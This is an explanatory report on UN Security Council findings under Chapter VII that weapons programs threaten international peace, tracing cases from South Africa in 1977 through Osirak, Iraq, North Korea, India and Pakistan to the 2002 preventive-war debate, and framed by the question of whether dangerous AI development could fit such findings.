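# Security Council findings that weapons programs threaten international peace, and whether dangerous AI development would fit them

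## Threats to the peace and armed attacks in the UN Charter

UN member states have given the United Nations Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council's powers come from the United Nations Charter, a treaty signed in 1945, and the strongest of them are in Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51). Under Article 39, the Council can make a determination, which is a formal finding that a situation threatens the peace, breaches it or amounts to an act of aggression. A threat to the peace is the broadest of these categories, and the Council can find one even if nobody has used force. After making a determination, the Council can impose measures that every UN member must carry out.

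The Council has used Chapter VII against weapons programs as well as wars. It acted on South Africa's arms in 1977 and, from 2006, on the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran. A more recent question is whether it could do the same about dangerous AI development, meaning the building of an AI system that could cause mass harm through misuse or loss of human control, even if no one intends an attack. The legal response depends largely on whether such a danger counts as a threat to the peace, which the Council can act on, or as an armed attack, which entitles a state to use force in self-defense without the Council's permission.

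### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids UN members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. The same ban exists in customary law, which is unwritten and develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, confirmed this in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, and both governments in the case agreed.

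Oscar Schachter wrote in *The Right of States to Use Armed Force* that the Charter expressly allows force in only two cases: self-defense when an armed attack occurs, and armed action that the Security Council authorizes. Most arguments about whether a war is legal concern whether it fits one of these cases.

Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which would often include research, industry and armament. But the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so once the Council has made a determination, a government cannot object to such measures on the ground that its laboratories are a domestic matter.

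### From determination to enforcement

The Charter defines none of the three categories in Article 39. A breach of the peace or an act of aggression usually means that someone has already used force. A threat to the peace requires neither force nor a breach of law. The Council decides whether one exists, and courts have mostly deferred to its judgment. If the Council finds none of the three, it can still act under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. It may then investigate a situation and recommend a solution, but it generally cannot impose one.

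In the Council's early years, its members took this requirement seriously. A sub-committee reported in 1946 that the activities of Franco's regime in Spain were not an existing threat to the peace, and that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction to order enforcement. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of the book *The UN Security Council and International Law*, describes this episode and some later cases in which the Council was less strict. In 1965 the Council demanded a ceasefire between India and Pakistan without any determination. It did so again in 1967 in the Six Day War, which it described only as a "menacing situation", and its later sanctions on Iran also lack an explicit determination. The determination was arguably implicit in these cases, but according to the chapter, the Council should make one before it uses any part of Chapter VII.

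Before the Security Council decides how to respond to a situation, Article 40 lets it "call upon" the parties to comply with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire or a withdrawal of troops, to stop the situation from getting worse. These measures are temporary and do not decide which party is in the right. "Call upon" sounds like a request, and in 1947 Council members disagreed over whether their call for a ceasefire in Indonesia was made under Article 40 and therefore binding. Later resolutions were clearer. In July 1948 the Council ordered a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 and gave the parties in Jerusalem twenty-four hours to comply. In 1990 it cited the article when it demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait.

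Sanctions come under Article 41, which allows any measure "not involving the use of armed force". Some of its examples are dated, such as interrupting telegraphic and radio communication, but the list is open-ended and the Council has used it inventively. As *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* recounts, the Council has imposed arms embargoes, frozen assets, banned individuals from traveling and stopped trade in diamonds, timber and coal. It has also set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, fixed the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and created a commission that paid out about $52.4 billion for losses from Iraq's invasion. Fourteen sanctions regimes were in force in January 2022, and Article 41 does not limit how long a measure may last.

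As a final step, the Council may use air, sea or land forces under Article 42 if it considers that measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be" allow the Council to use force without trying sanctions first. The drafters expected member states to place troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement under Article 43. No state has concluded such an agreement, so the Council instead authorizes willing governments to act, as it did against Iraq in November 1990.

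Under Article 25, members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, and under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty. The United Kingdom and the United States wanted Libya to surrender two Libyan officials whom they suspected of bombing Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Libya refused, relying on the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on crimes against civil aviation. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to surrender the two men and imposed a flight ban and an arms embargo until it did. Because of Article 103, Libya could no longer lawfully rely on the Convention to refuse.

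In practice the Council needed other governments to keep applying the sanctions against Libya. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop complying unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country. The two governments then agreed to a trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* treats this dependence on member states as the most important check on the Council's power. The Libyan case supports that view, since states became less willing to comply even though they were still obliged to.

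### The vote

Any Security Council decision beyond procedure needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto, which is a negative vote from a permanent member. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has never required all five to vote yes. As the United Nations' *Voting System* explains, a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it may abstain. According to the website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a resolution could pass with no permanent member in favor, provided that none voted against it.

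Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI and on efforts at regional settlement under Article 52. The requirement does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto a determination about its own conduct.

Council members rarely insist on the duty to abstain, even where it applies. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft also urged a peaceful resolution of the dispute through dialogue, which placed it within Chapter VI. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) reports that no member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia raised the rule in general terms in October 2014, and Ukraine complained in 2016 that states "blatantly ignored" it.

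### Self-defense and the gravity of an attack

Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. Collective self-defense lets allies aid the victim. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council at once.

The central issue in the *Nicaragua* case was what counts as an armed attack. In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and was responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan ports. It called this collective self-defense on behalf of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, citing weapons it accused Nicaragua of sending to rebels in El Salvador. An American reservation kept the International Court of Justice from applying the Charter directly, so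 the judges decided the case under customary law.

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. The test is the operation's "scale and effects". A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the same operation by a regular army would have been an armed attack rather than a "mere frontier incident". Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack. The Court found that the flow of arms into El Salvador would not have been one even at its peak, and even if Nicaragua's government had been behind it.

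Arming another country's rebels may be an unlawful use of force or intervention, but it does not give other states the right to respond with collective force. The judges declined to decide how the victim state may respond on its own.

A state's response to an armed attack must be necessary and proportionate. The American measures were unnecessary because they began months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' major offensive, when the main danger had already passed. The mining of ports and attacks on oil installations were also out of proportion to whatever aid the rebels had received. The United States also never reported its actions to the Council. Customary law does not require a report for self-defense to be lawful, but the judges took its absence as a sign that the United States did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense.

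Later cases depended on proof. After a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* in 1987 and a mine damaged the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* in 1988, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The International Court of Justice (2003) put the burden of proof on the United States and found that it had not shown that Iran was responsible for either incident. The evidence that the platforms were militarily important was also weak, so they would have been a poor target even if Iran had been responsible.

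Two years later Uganda lost a similar argument in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda said it had sent its army deep into Congo in 1998 to stop raids by a rebel group based there. The judges found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the raids. The Ugandan high command's statement of its aims listed five "legitimate security interests". Four concerned things that might happen, such as an invasion or a power vacuum, and only one responded to past acts. The judges called these needs "essentially preventative" and held that the aims did not fit the concept of self-defense. They left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces when no government is responsible for them.

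How much proof a state needs remains unclear. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), the judges preferred contemporaneous accounts from people with direct knowledge and treated material prepared for the case with caution. This ranking does not establish how strong the evidence as a whole must be. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* argues that the judgment applied a standard in some passages and contradicted it in several others.

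### Attacks that have not yet happened

Read literally, the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 would require a state to wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defense. The International Court of Justice expressed no view on whether a state may respond to an imminent attack in its 1986 and 2005 judgments, because the parties had not raised the question in either case.

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, argues in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful unless the Council has authorized them. The opposing view relies on older law. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, and Daniel Webster and Lord Ashburton later exchanged letters for their governments about when such an act could be lawful. The Law Gazette calls this correspondence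 the foundational statement of anticipatory self-defense. It requires the need to act to be instant and overwhelming, with no choice of means and no moment for deliberation. Fair Observer's description of the doctrine's basis in customary law as "narrow, contested but not implausible" seems fair.

Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defense must still define when an attack is imminent. Imminence requires clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a narrow window of time in which the defender must act, according to Middle East Eye. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Self-Defense*, a UN panel in 2004 accepted action against imminent danger as self-defense but rejected preventive force, which is used against a danger that is not yet imminent.

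The line is hard to apply, and people who rely on imminence have reached opposite conclusions about the Israeli and American attacks on Iran. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends Israel's action as a lawful response to an imminent attack. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that no such attack existed "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence", since Iran had no nuclear weapon and nobody had shown that it would use one. In March 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, argued that the United States faced an imminent threat because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would probably respond by hitting American bases. On this reasoning, an ally's decision to attack would itself create the imminent threat. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack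 Against Iran* rejects Rubio's argument as not credible.

### How the two powers fit together

| | Council enforcement | Self-defense |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A determination under Article 39, for which a threat to the peace is enough | An armed attack or, on a disputed view, an imminent one |
| Who decides | At least nine of the fifteen Council members, with no veto | The state under attack; the Council or a court may judge its claim later |
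| Evidence needed | No standard in the Charter; enough to persuade the members | Proof of an armed attack for which the target state is responsible; the standard is unsettled |
| Permitted measures | Provisional measures, sanctions and other steps short of force, or force | Force that is necessary and proportionate |
| When the power ends | No fixed limit; the Council decides | When defense is no longer necessary, or once the Council has taken the necessary measures |

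A danger can be a threat to the peace without being an armed attack. When the Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992, it found a threat in the government's failure to renounce terrorism and to respond to requests over the Lockerbie suspects. That failure would not have justified the use of force against Libya in self-defense. The Council may also treat the supply of arms to rebels as a threat, even though it fell short of an armed attack in the *Nicaragua* case.

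A single event can also be both a threat to the peace and an armed attack. The day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Council called them a threat to international peace and, in the same resolution, recognized the right of self-defense. The United States could then use force under Article 51, and later that month the Council obliged all states to freeze terrorists' assets.

The Council's measures can conflict with a state's right of self-defense. In 1991 the Council placed an arms embargo on all of the former Yugoslavia, and Bosnia's supporters in the Organization of the Islamic Conference argued that the embargo was illegal because it kept Bosnia from defending itself. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* doubts this argument because, under Article 51, self-defense does not limit what the Council may do.

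A veto can leave a real danger with no collective response, but it does not widen the right of self-defense. In 1949, in a dispute over British minesweeping in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice refused to accept a right of forcible intervention "whatever be the present defects in international organization", and it repeated the passage in 1986. The judges feared that the most powerful states would keep such a right for themselves. So a government that sees a neighbor building a dangerous weapon, with no sign that an attack is near, has to take its case to the Council, even when it knows it will lose the vote.

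## First findings on arms programs, 1977 to 1998

The Security Council first declared a country's weapons a threat to the peace in 1977, when it acted against South Africa. Fifteen years later, its members used nearly the same words about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in general. Between those two statements, the Council invoked Chapter VII over a weapons program only when the government had also attacked its neighbors.

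### The embargo on South Africa

In 1963 the Council called for a voluntary embargo on arms sales to South Africa, where a white minority ruled under apartheid, a system of racial segregation. Pressure for a binding embargo grew after police killed schoolchildren in the Soweto uprising of June 1976, and again in August 1977, when Soviet satellite images showed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. African states wanted sanctions that went well beyond arms, and on October 31, 1977, France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed three of their draft resolutions.

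Four days later all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for a narrower text, *Resolution 418 (1977)*. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council determined that "the acquisition by South Africa of arms and related material" was "a threat to the maintenance of international peace and security". The resolution was the first to impose mandatory sanctions on a UN member.

In the operative paragraph, the Council found that South Africa's buying of arms was a threat, "having regard to the policies and acts of the South African Government". The preamble listed these as repression at home, a military build-up and attacks on neighboring states. This finding is narrower than the account in EBSCO's *United Nations Imposes an Arms Embargo on South Africa*, which describes the embargo as a response to the threat that apartheid posed. Most governments buy arms, and no rule forbade South Africa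 to do so, but the Council treated this ordinary and lawful activity as a threat because of who was doing it.

Resolution 418 gave less space to nuclear weapons. In the preamble the Council was "gravely concerned" that South Africa was on the threshold of producing them, and in paragraph 4 it decided that all states "shall refrain from any co-operation" with South Africa in making or developing them. This order was binding and came decades before the sanctions on North Korea. But the resolution placed obligations only on suppliers. The Council did not tell South Africa to stop its nuclear work, disarm or admit inspectors. It also left a gap for conventional arms, since it only called upon states to review their existing manufacturing licenses "with a view to terminating them".

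The arms embargo had little immediate effect, according to EBSCO, because South Africa could already make most of what its army needed. The nuclear program continued. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed them in 1993.

### The strike on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq called the reactor Tamuz-1, but it is better known as Osirak. Iraq complained to the Council, which held nine meetings on the case.

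Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, said that his country had used its "inherent and natural right of self-defense" within the meaning of Article 51. The UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) records that Uganda's ambassador quoted this claim and rejected it, arguing that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that a nuclear research center was not an armed attack. The ambassador added that the raid could not meet the older *Caroline* standard, under which the need to act must leave "no moment for deliberation", because Israel's own leaders had described months of planning and rehearsal. The British ambassador also found "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense". Spain's ambassador objected that preventive action would let a state act as judge, party and policeman toward another country.

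Blum answered at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), on June 19. His factual argument was that Iraq had abundant oil and no commercial nuclear energy program, and that it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel although France had offered a less enriched kind, called Caramel, that the reactor could have run on. He said Iraq was also buying natural uranium on at least four continents. He relied heavily on a memorandum by three French scientists, who calculated that Iraq already had enough enriched uranium for two bombs and that the reactor could yield enough plutonium for about one more each year.

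The other part was legal. Blum argued that the *Caroline* test was obsolete, not that the raid met it, and that applying it to a state facing nuclear destruction would be "an emasculation" of the right of self-defense. He cited Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that it would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter" to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. An Iraqi delegate then read out the whole passage, including the sentences Blum had left out. In those sentences, Waldock required states to go to the United Nations first, and accepted force only if the UN's response was obstructed, delayed or inadequate and an attack was imminent "within the strict doctrine of the *Caroline*".

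The facts were harder to settle. Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sigvard Eklund, the agency's head, told the Council that inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material in January 1981, including the only French fuel delivered so far, which contained about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent. Eklund agreed that the reactor could in principle make plutonium, perhaps 8 kilograms a year, roughly the amount the agency considered significant. But Iraq would have had to surround the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium so large that an inspector would see it. Israel also said it had destroyed a secret laboratory beneath the reactor, but inspectors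 knew that space well, and it held the machinery for the control rods.

Blum's strongest point was his reply that inspectors came to Osirak only three or four times a year, usually gave notice, and could look only at what Iraq had declared. They would miss a plant built in secret elsewhere. Japan's ambassador thought such suspicions should be taken to the IAEA, and that going straight to military measures was unjustifiable.

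*Resolution 487 (1981)*, which the Security Council adopted unanimously, "strongly condemns" Israel's raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a "clear violation of the Charter". The preamble attributes the "danger to international peace and security" to the "premeditated Israeli air attack", and the Council did not find that the reactor posed a danger. It recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program, noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards and that Israel had not joined the NPT, and called upon Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under inspection. It also considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress".

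Resolution 487 does not mention Chapter VII, and "danger" is not one of the three categories in Article 39. Uganda, East Germany and the Soviet Union had wanted the Council to go further. Iraq's foreign minister blamed the American veto for the lack of sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had said that the United States would not approve any decision that harmed Israel's basic interests.

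Kirkpatrick also gave a different reason for voting yes. Other speakers said that Israel had no right to strike because no armed attack had occurred. In the American view, Israel had broken the Charter because it "failed to exhaust peaceful means". By that reasoning, a strike could be lawful once diplomacy had failed. So although the vote was unanimous, the members agreed only that this strike was illegal and still disagreed about preventive force.

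### No general limit on armaments

Five years later, in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that international law has no rules "whereby the level of armaments of a sovereign State can be limited", except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself to excess and that this proved its aggressive intent, but the judges refused to consider the complaint. The principle applied to all states without exception, so it would have covered Iraq if Iraq had been outside the NPT and openly building a bomb.

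The Council's role is more important because a neighbor cannot treat a build-up as an armed attack, and can treat it as a legal wrong only if the arming state has promised to refrain from it. But every UN member has agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. A binding order to disarm, such as the one the Council gave in 1991, can therefore rest on the state's consent to the Charter, even if the state never consented to that particular limit. The judges did not discuss this because the case concerned American conduct, not a Council decision.

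### Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. That day, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 660 (1990)*, in which it determined that there was a "breach of international peace and security" and demanded that Iraq withdraw. It cited Articles 39 and 40 by number, which it has rarely done.

Four days later, with Iraq still in Kuwait, the Council imposed sanctions. *Resolution 661 (1990)* affirmed the right of individual or collective self-defense "in response to the armed attack by Iraq against Kuwait" and invoked Chapter VII in the next line. It banned almost all trade with Iraq, except in medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Thirteen members voted in favor, and Cuba and Yemen abstained.

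The Council called the invasion an "armed attack", the term in Article 51, and so confirmed that Kuwait's allies could lawfully help defend it while the Council applied its own measures. One could argue that a trade embargo was itself enough to end that right, but the Council made this argument hard to sustain by affirming the right in the same text that imposed the embargo. Nobody needed to ask in these weeks whether Iraq's weapons were a threat in themselves, because Iraqi troops were in Kuwait City.

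The Council addressed Iraq's weapons after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. On April 3, the UN Security Council's *S/RES/687 (1991)* set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the terms as among the strictest measures of surrender in military history, and Iraq's ambassador called the text "a very bad resolution". Iraq accepted it three days after the vote.

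In Resolution 687, the Council again acted under Chapter VII. In the preamble it referred to reports that Iraq had tried to acquire materials for a nuclear weapons program, contrary to its NPT obligations, and to Iraq's use of ballistic missiles in unprovoked attacks. It also noted the "threat that all weapons of mass destruction pose" to the peace of "the area". This comes close to a determination about weapons, but the Council did not put it in an operative paragraph, and the words "the area" confined it to the Middle East. The resolution's firm legal basis was still the breach of the peace the Council had found in August 1990.

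On that ground the Council went much further than it had with South Africa, since the orders now fell on the state that held the weapons:

- Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers.
- It had to declare what it held within fifteen days.
- A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect any site it chose and supervise the destruction.
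- The IAEA would do the same for nuclear material, and Iraq had to agree never to acquire nuclear weapons.
- Other states could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

Iraq also had to pay for the destruction, as the Council decided in June 1991.

### What the inspectors destroyed

Iraq and the inspectors clashed in the first months. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as a team tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In August the Council condemned Iraq for a "material breach" of its obligations. In September Iraq held another team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons program.

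UNSCOM reported that its teams supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, about 38,500 filled and unfilled chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of chemicals used to make such agents. Iraq had imported 819 missiles with a banned range, and the commission eventually accounted for all but two. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq had used to make anthrax and botulinum toxin and had presented as an animal-feed factory. The IAEA destroyed the main buildings at Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to design and assemble nuclear bombs, and had removed the last weapons-usable uranium from the country by February 1994.

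Much of this would have stayed hidden if the inspectors had relied on Iraq's declarations. Until July 1995, Iraq denied having had an offensive biological program. It admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan that August. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so UNSCOM could not verify some of Iraq's statements, even true ones.

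The discoveries also bear on the Osirak debate. Iraq had run a large enrichment program at undeclared sites, outside IAEA safeguards, as the French memorandum had warned it could. After invading Kuwait, it had also begun a crash effort to make a single bomb by extracting enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, including the French fuel that had survived the Israeli raid. So Israel had good reason to distrust the inspections. That does not make the strike lawful, because Israel would have had to show that an attack was imminent, and all of this happened years after 1981. Historians also disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or led Iraq to hide and expand its program.

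Inspections ended in December 1998, when UNSCOM withdrew its staff shortly before American and British air strikes. Uncertainty about what remained became the main public argument for the 2003 war. The 1990s inspections are an impressive example of what the Council can do about weapons, and they destroyed far more than the coalition's bombing had. They are a weaker precedent for other countries, because Iraq had invaded a neighbor, lost a war and agreed to the terms, and it could not freely sell its oil until it complied.

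### The statement of January 1992

On January 31, 1992, the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. John Major, the British prime minister, presided, and George H. W. Bush, Boris Yeltsin, François Mitterrand and Li Peng attended. The mood was hopeful because the Cold War was over and Iraq had been defeated, but Bush warned that "the specter of mass destruction remains all too real", according to remarks published by his presidential library.

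Major read out a statement on behalf of all fifteen members, which the UN issued as document S/23500, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992). The members agreed that proliferation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction of any kind, "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". Unlike the 1977 finding, this finding named no country and did not depend on anyone's conduct, and unlike the preamble of Resolution 687, it was not limited to a region.

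The members then committed themselves to working against the spread of technology "related to the research for or production of such weapons", which covers a stage well before any weapon exists. They also promised to take "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified them of any violations.

The 1992 statement was probably not a determination under Article 39, although one can argue that it was, since it repeats the article's language and the Charter does not prescribe a form for determinations. Council members agree on presidential statements without a vote, and the Charter does not mention such statements. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice advised that whether a Council resolution binds states depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it invokes. Under the same approach, the 1992 statement would carry little legal weight,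 because it does not mention Chapter VII, gives no orders, and makes promises only about what the members themselves will do.

The rest of the document supports this reading. Earlier in the statement, the members said that instability "in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had also produced "threats to peace and security". They left those problems to the UN membership as a whole, working through "the appropriate bodies". Nobody thought the Council had given itself the power to impose sanctions over poverty. If "threat" was a political description in that passage, it is hard to read it as a legal finding a page later, though the sentence on proliferation is more definite. The statement is best read as notice that the members were ready to treat proliferation as a threat, but would still have to make the legal determination case by case.

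### North Korea in 1993

The first case, North Korea, came within fifteen months. The country had joined the NPT in 1985, but IAEA inspectors who began work there in 1992 found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

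On April 1 the agency's Board of Governors found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. The agency's director general then informally briefed the Council on the non-compliance and on the agency's inability to verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material (IAEA, 1993). Council members had promised "appropriate measures" in exactly this situation.

The Council's response, Resolution 825 of May 11, 1993, was mild. It "calls upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement. The Council also asked the IAEA to keep consulting and said it would consider further action "if necessary". It did not invoke Chapter VII or find a threat to the peace. The preamble borrows the 1992 statement's passage about the "crucial contribution" that progress on non-proliferation can make to peace, but omits the sentence about a threat. China and Pakistan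 abstained despite the mild wording.

The 1992 statement had therefore not settled the matter, even for an NPT member that the IAEA had formally reported. China had joined in the statement but wanted to deal with North Korea through negotiation, and it could have vetoed any sanctions. Talks with the United States produced results for a time. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, and agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium program. The Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea over nuclear weapons until 2006.

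### India and Pakistan in 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan on May 28 and 30. Neither country had joined the NPT, so the tests did not violate it. The Council first responded with presidential statements. Kyodo's *Text of U.N. Security Council resolution on N-tests* (1998) reproduces the statement on Pakistan, though its headline mistakenly calls it a resolution. In the statement, the Council "strongly deplores" the tests and describes them as contrary to a de facto moratorium on testing.

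The Council adopted Resolution 1172 on June 6, 1998. The United Nations press release *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) gives the text and the debate. In the resolution, the Council "condemns" the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan and "demands" that both countries refrain from more. It also calls upon them "immediately to stop their nuclear weapon development programmes", and to stop developing missiles that could carry such weapons and producing material for bombs. The Council had never before passed a resolution asking so much of a state that was neither at war nor under a treaty obligation to disarm.

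This time the Council included its 1992 sentence on proliferation in the preamble. India was a member of the Council in 1992, and its prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, was at the table when Major read the statement out.

But Resolution 1172 does not mention Chapter VII or determine that the Indian and Pakistani tests threatened the peace. Its operative text recognizes the tests as "a serious threat to global efforts towards nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament", while the resolution expresses only "grave concern" about the region. The Council had used a similar phrase in 1981, when it called the Osirak raid a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards. Both resolutions identified a threat to the system of treaties and inspections, which Article 39 does not protect.

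The measures in 1998 were correspondingly soft. In 1977 the Council decided that all states "shall refrain" from nuclear weapons cooperation with South Africa. The 1998 resolution only "encourages" states to prevent exports that could help the Indian and Pakistani programs. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, pointed out that the resolution contained no economic sanctions. He considered the ones that some governments had imposed on the two countries unjustified.

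Several speakers were uneasy about the Council's position because its five permanent members were the five recognized nuclear powers. Costa Rica, a sponsor of the text, admitted that the Council had not protested past nuclear tests "for reasons of global balance". The United Arab Emirates accused the Council of a double standard over Israel. Egypt wanted the Council to decide that any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was a threat to international peace, and to act on such threats without a veto. The permanent members, who held the veto, were unlikely to agree.

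Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, raised the legal objection that non-proliferation was "strictly not within [the Council's] competence". That was too broad, because Article 39 excludes no subject and the Council had found a threat in South Africa's arms purchases two decades earlier. He also said the Council was being asked to enforce non-proliferation for the first time, which was wrong, since UNSCOM was still at work in Iraq. But he had a point about Pakistan's own obligations. Pakistan had accepted no treaty limit on nuclear weapons, so under the *Nicaragua* rule only a binding Council decision could have imposed one. The Council could have made that decision under Chapter VII and chose not to. India and Pakistan kept their weapons and stayed outside the NPT.

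## The argument over preventive war, 2001 to 2005

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States argued that some weapons programs were too dangerous to leave to diplomacy, and that it could use force against them before an attack was imminent. By 2005, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and a panel he had appointed had published responses saying that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, but that only the Security Council can authorize force against a more distant danger.

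### Terrorism as an attack and a threat

The day after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1368 (2001)* recognized the right of self-defense and called the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", a threat to international peace and security. *Resolution 1373 (2001)* repeated both points on September 28.

In 2001 the Council recognized the right of self-defense in general terms, without naming an attacker or a state against which the United States could use force. It had been more exact in 1990, when it called Iraq's invasion of Kuwait an "armed attack". Its 2001 finding of a threat was broader, since "any act of international terrorism" includes attacks that nobody has yet planned. Neither 2001 resolution settled whether a state could use force against a government that had not attacked anyone but might one day give terrorists a weapon.

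### The American case for acting early

President George W. Bush's administration took up that question in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. In the cover letter, quoted in Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, Bush promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The administration made its legal argument in the fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*.

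Lawyers had long accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack, which they usually recognized by a visible mobilization of armies, navies and air forces. The administration replied that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such sign, because they would use weapons that are easy to hide and deliver in secret. It also doubted that the threat of retaliation would deter leaders who gambled with their people's lives, or terrorists who wanted to die. It concluded that governments had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat", and that the case for acting grew stronger as the possible harm increased, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

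The point about warning signs exposes a weakness in the *Caroline* standard, but the conclusion goes well beyond it. Imminence concerns whether an attack is coming and how soon, while the administration gave most weight to how bad an attack would be. Under its test, a large enough possible harm could justify a war even if the evidence that anyone intended to attack was weak. The administration called its policy preemption, a word lawyers usually reserve for force against an attack about to begin, but much of what it described was preventive force.

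The administration said it would not use force against every emerging threat and would try to agree with allies on which dangers were most serious. It also warned other nations not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". The chapter did not mention the Security Council.

Other governments resented that the United States claimed a right to preventive war only for itself, according to Brookings. Michael Doyle, a Columbia University professor, objected to what would happen if every state claimed it. According to Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, the same reasoning could have justified attacks on the Soviet Union and China just before they acquired nuclear weapons. If all states accepted it today, it could lead to war between India and Pakistan, or between China and Taiwan.

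### Resolution 1441

The first test was Iraq, which agreed in September 2002 to readmit weapons inspectors, who had been absent since 1998. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, the Bush administration kept pressing for a resolution that would authorize force if Iraq failed to comply. On November 8 all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, which did not explicitly authorize force.

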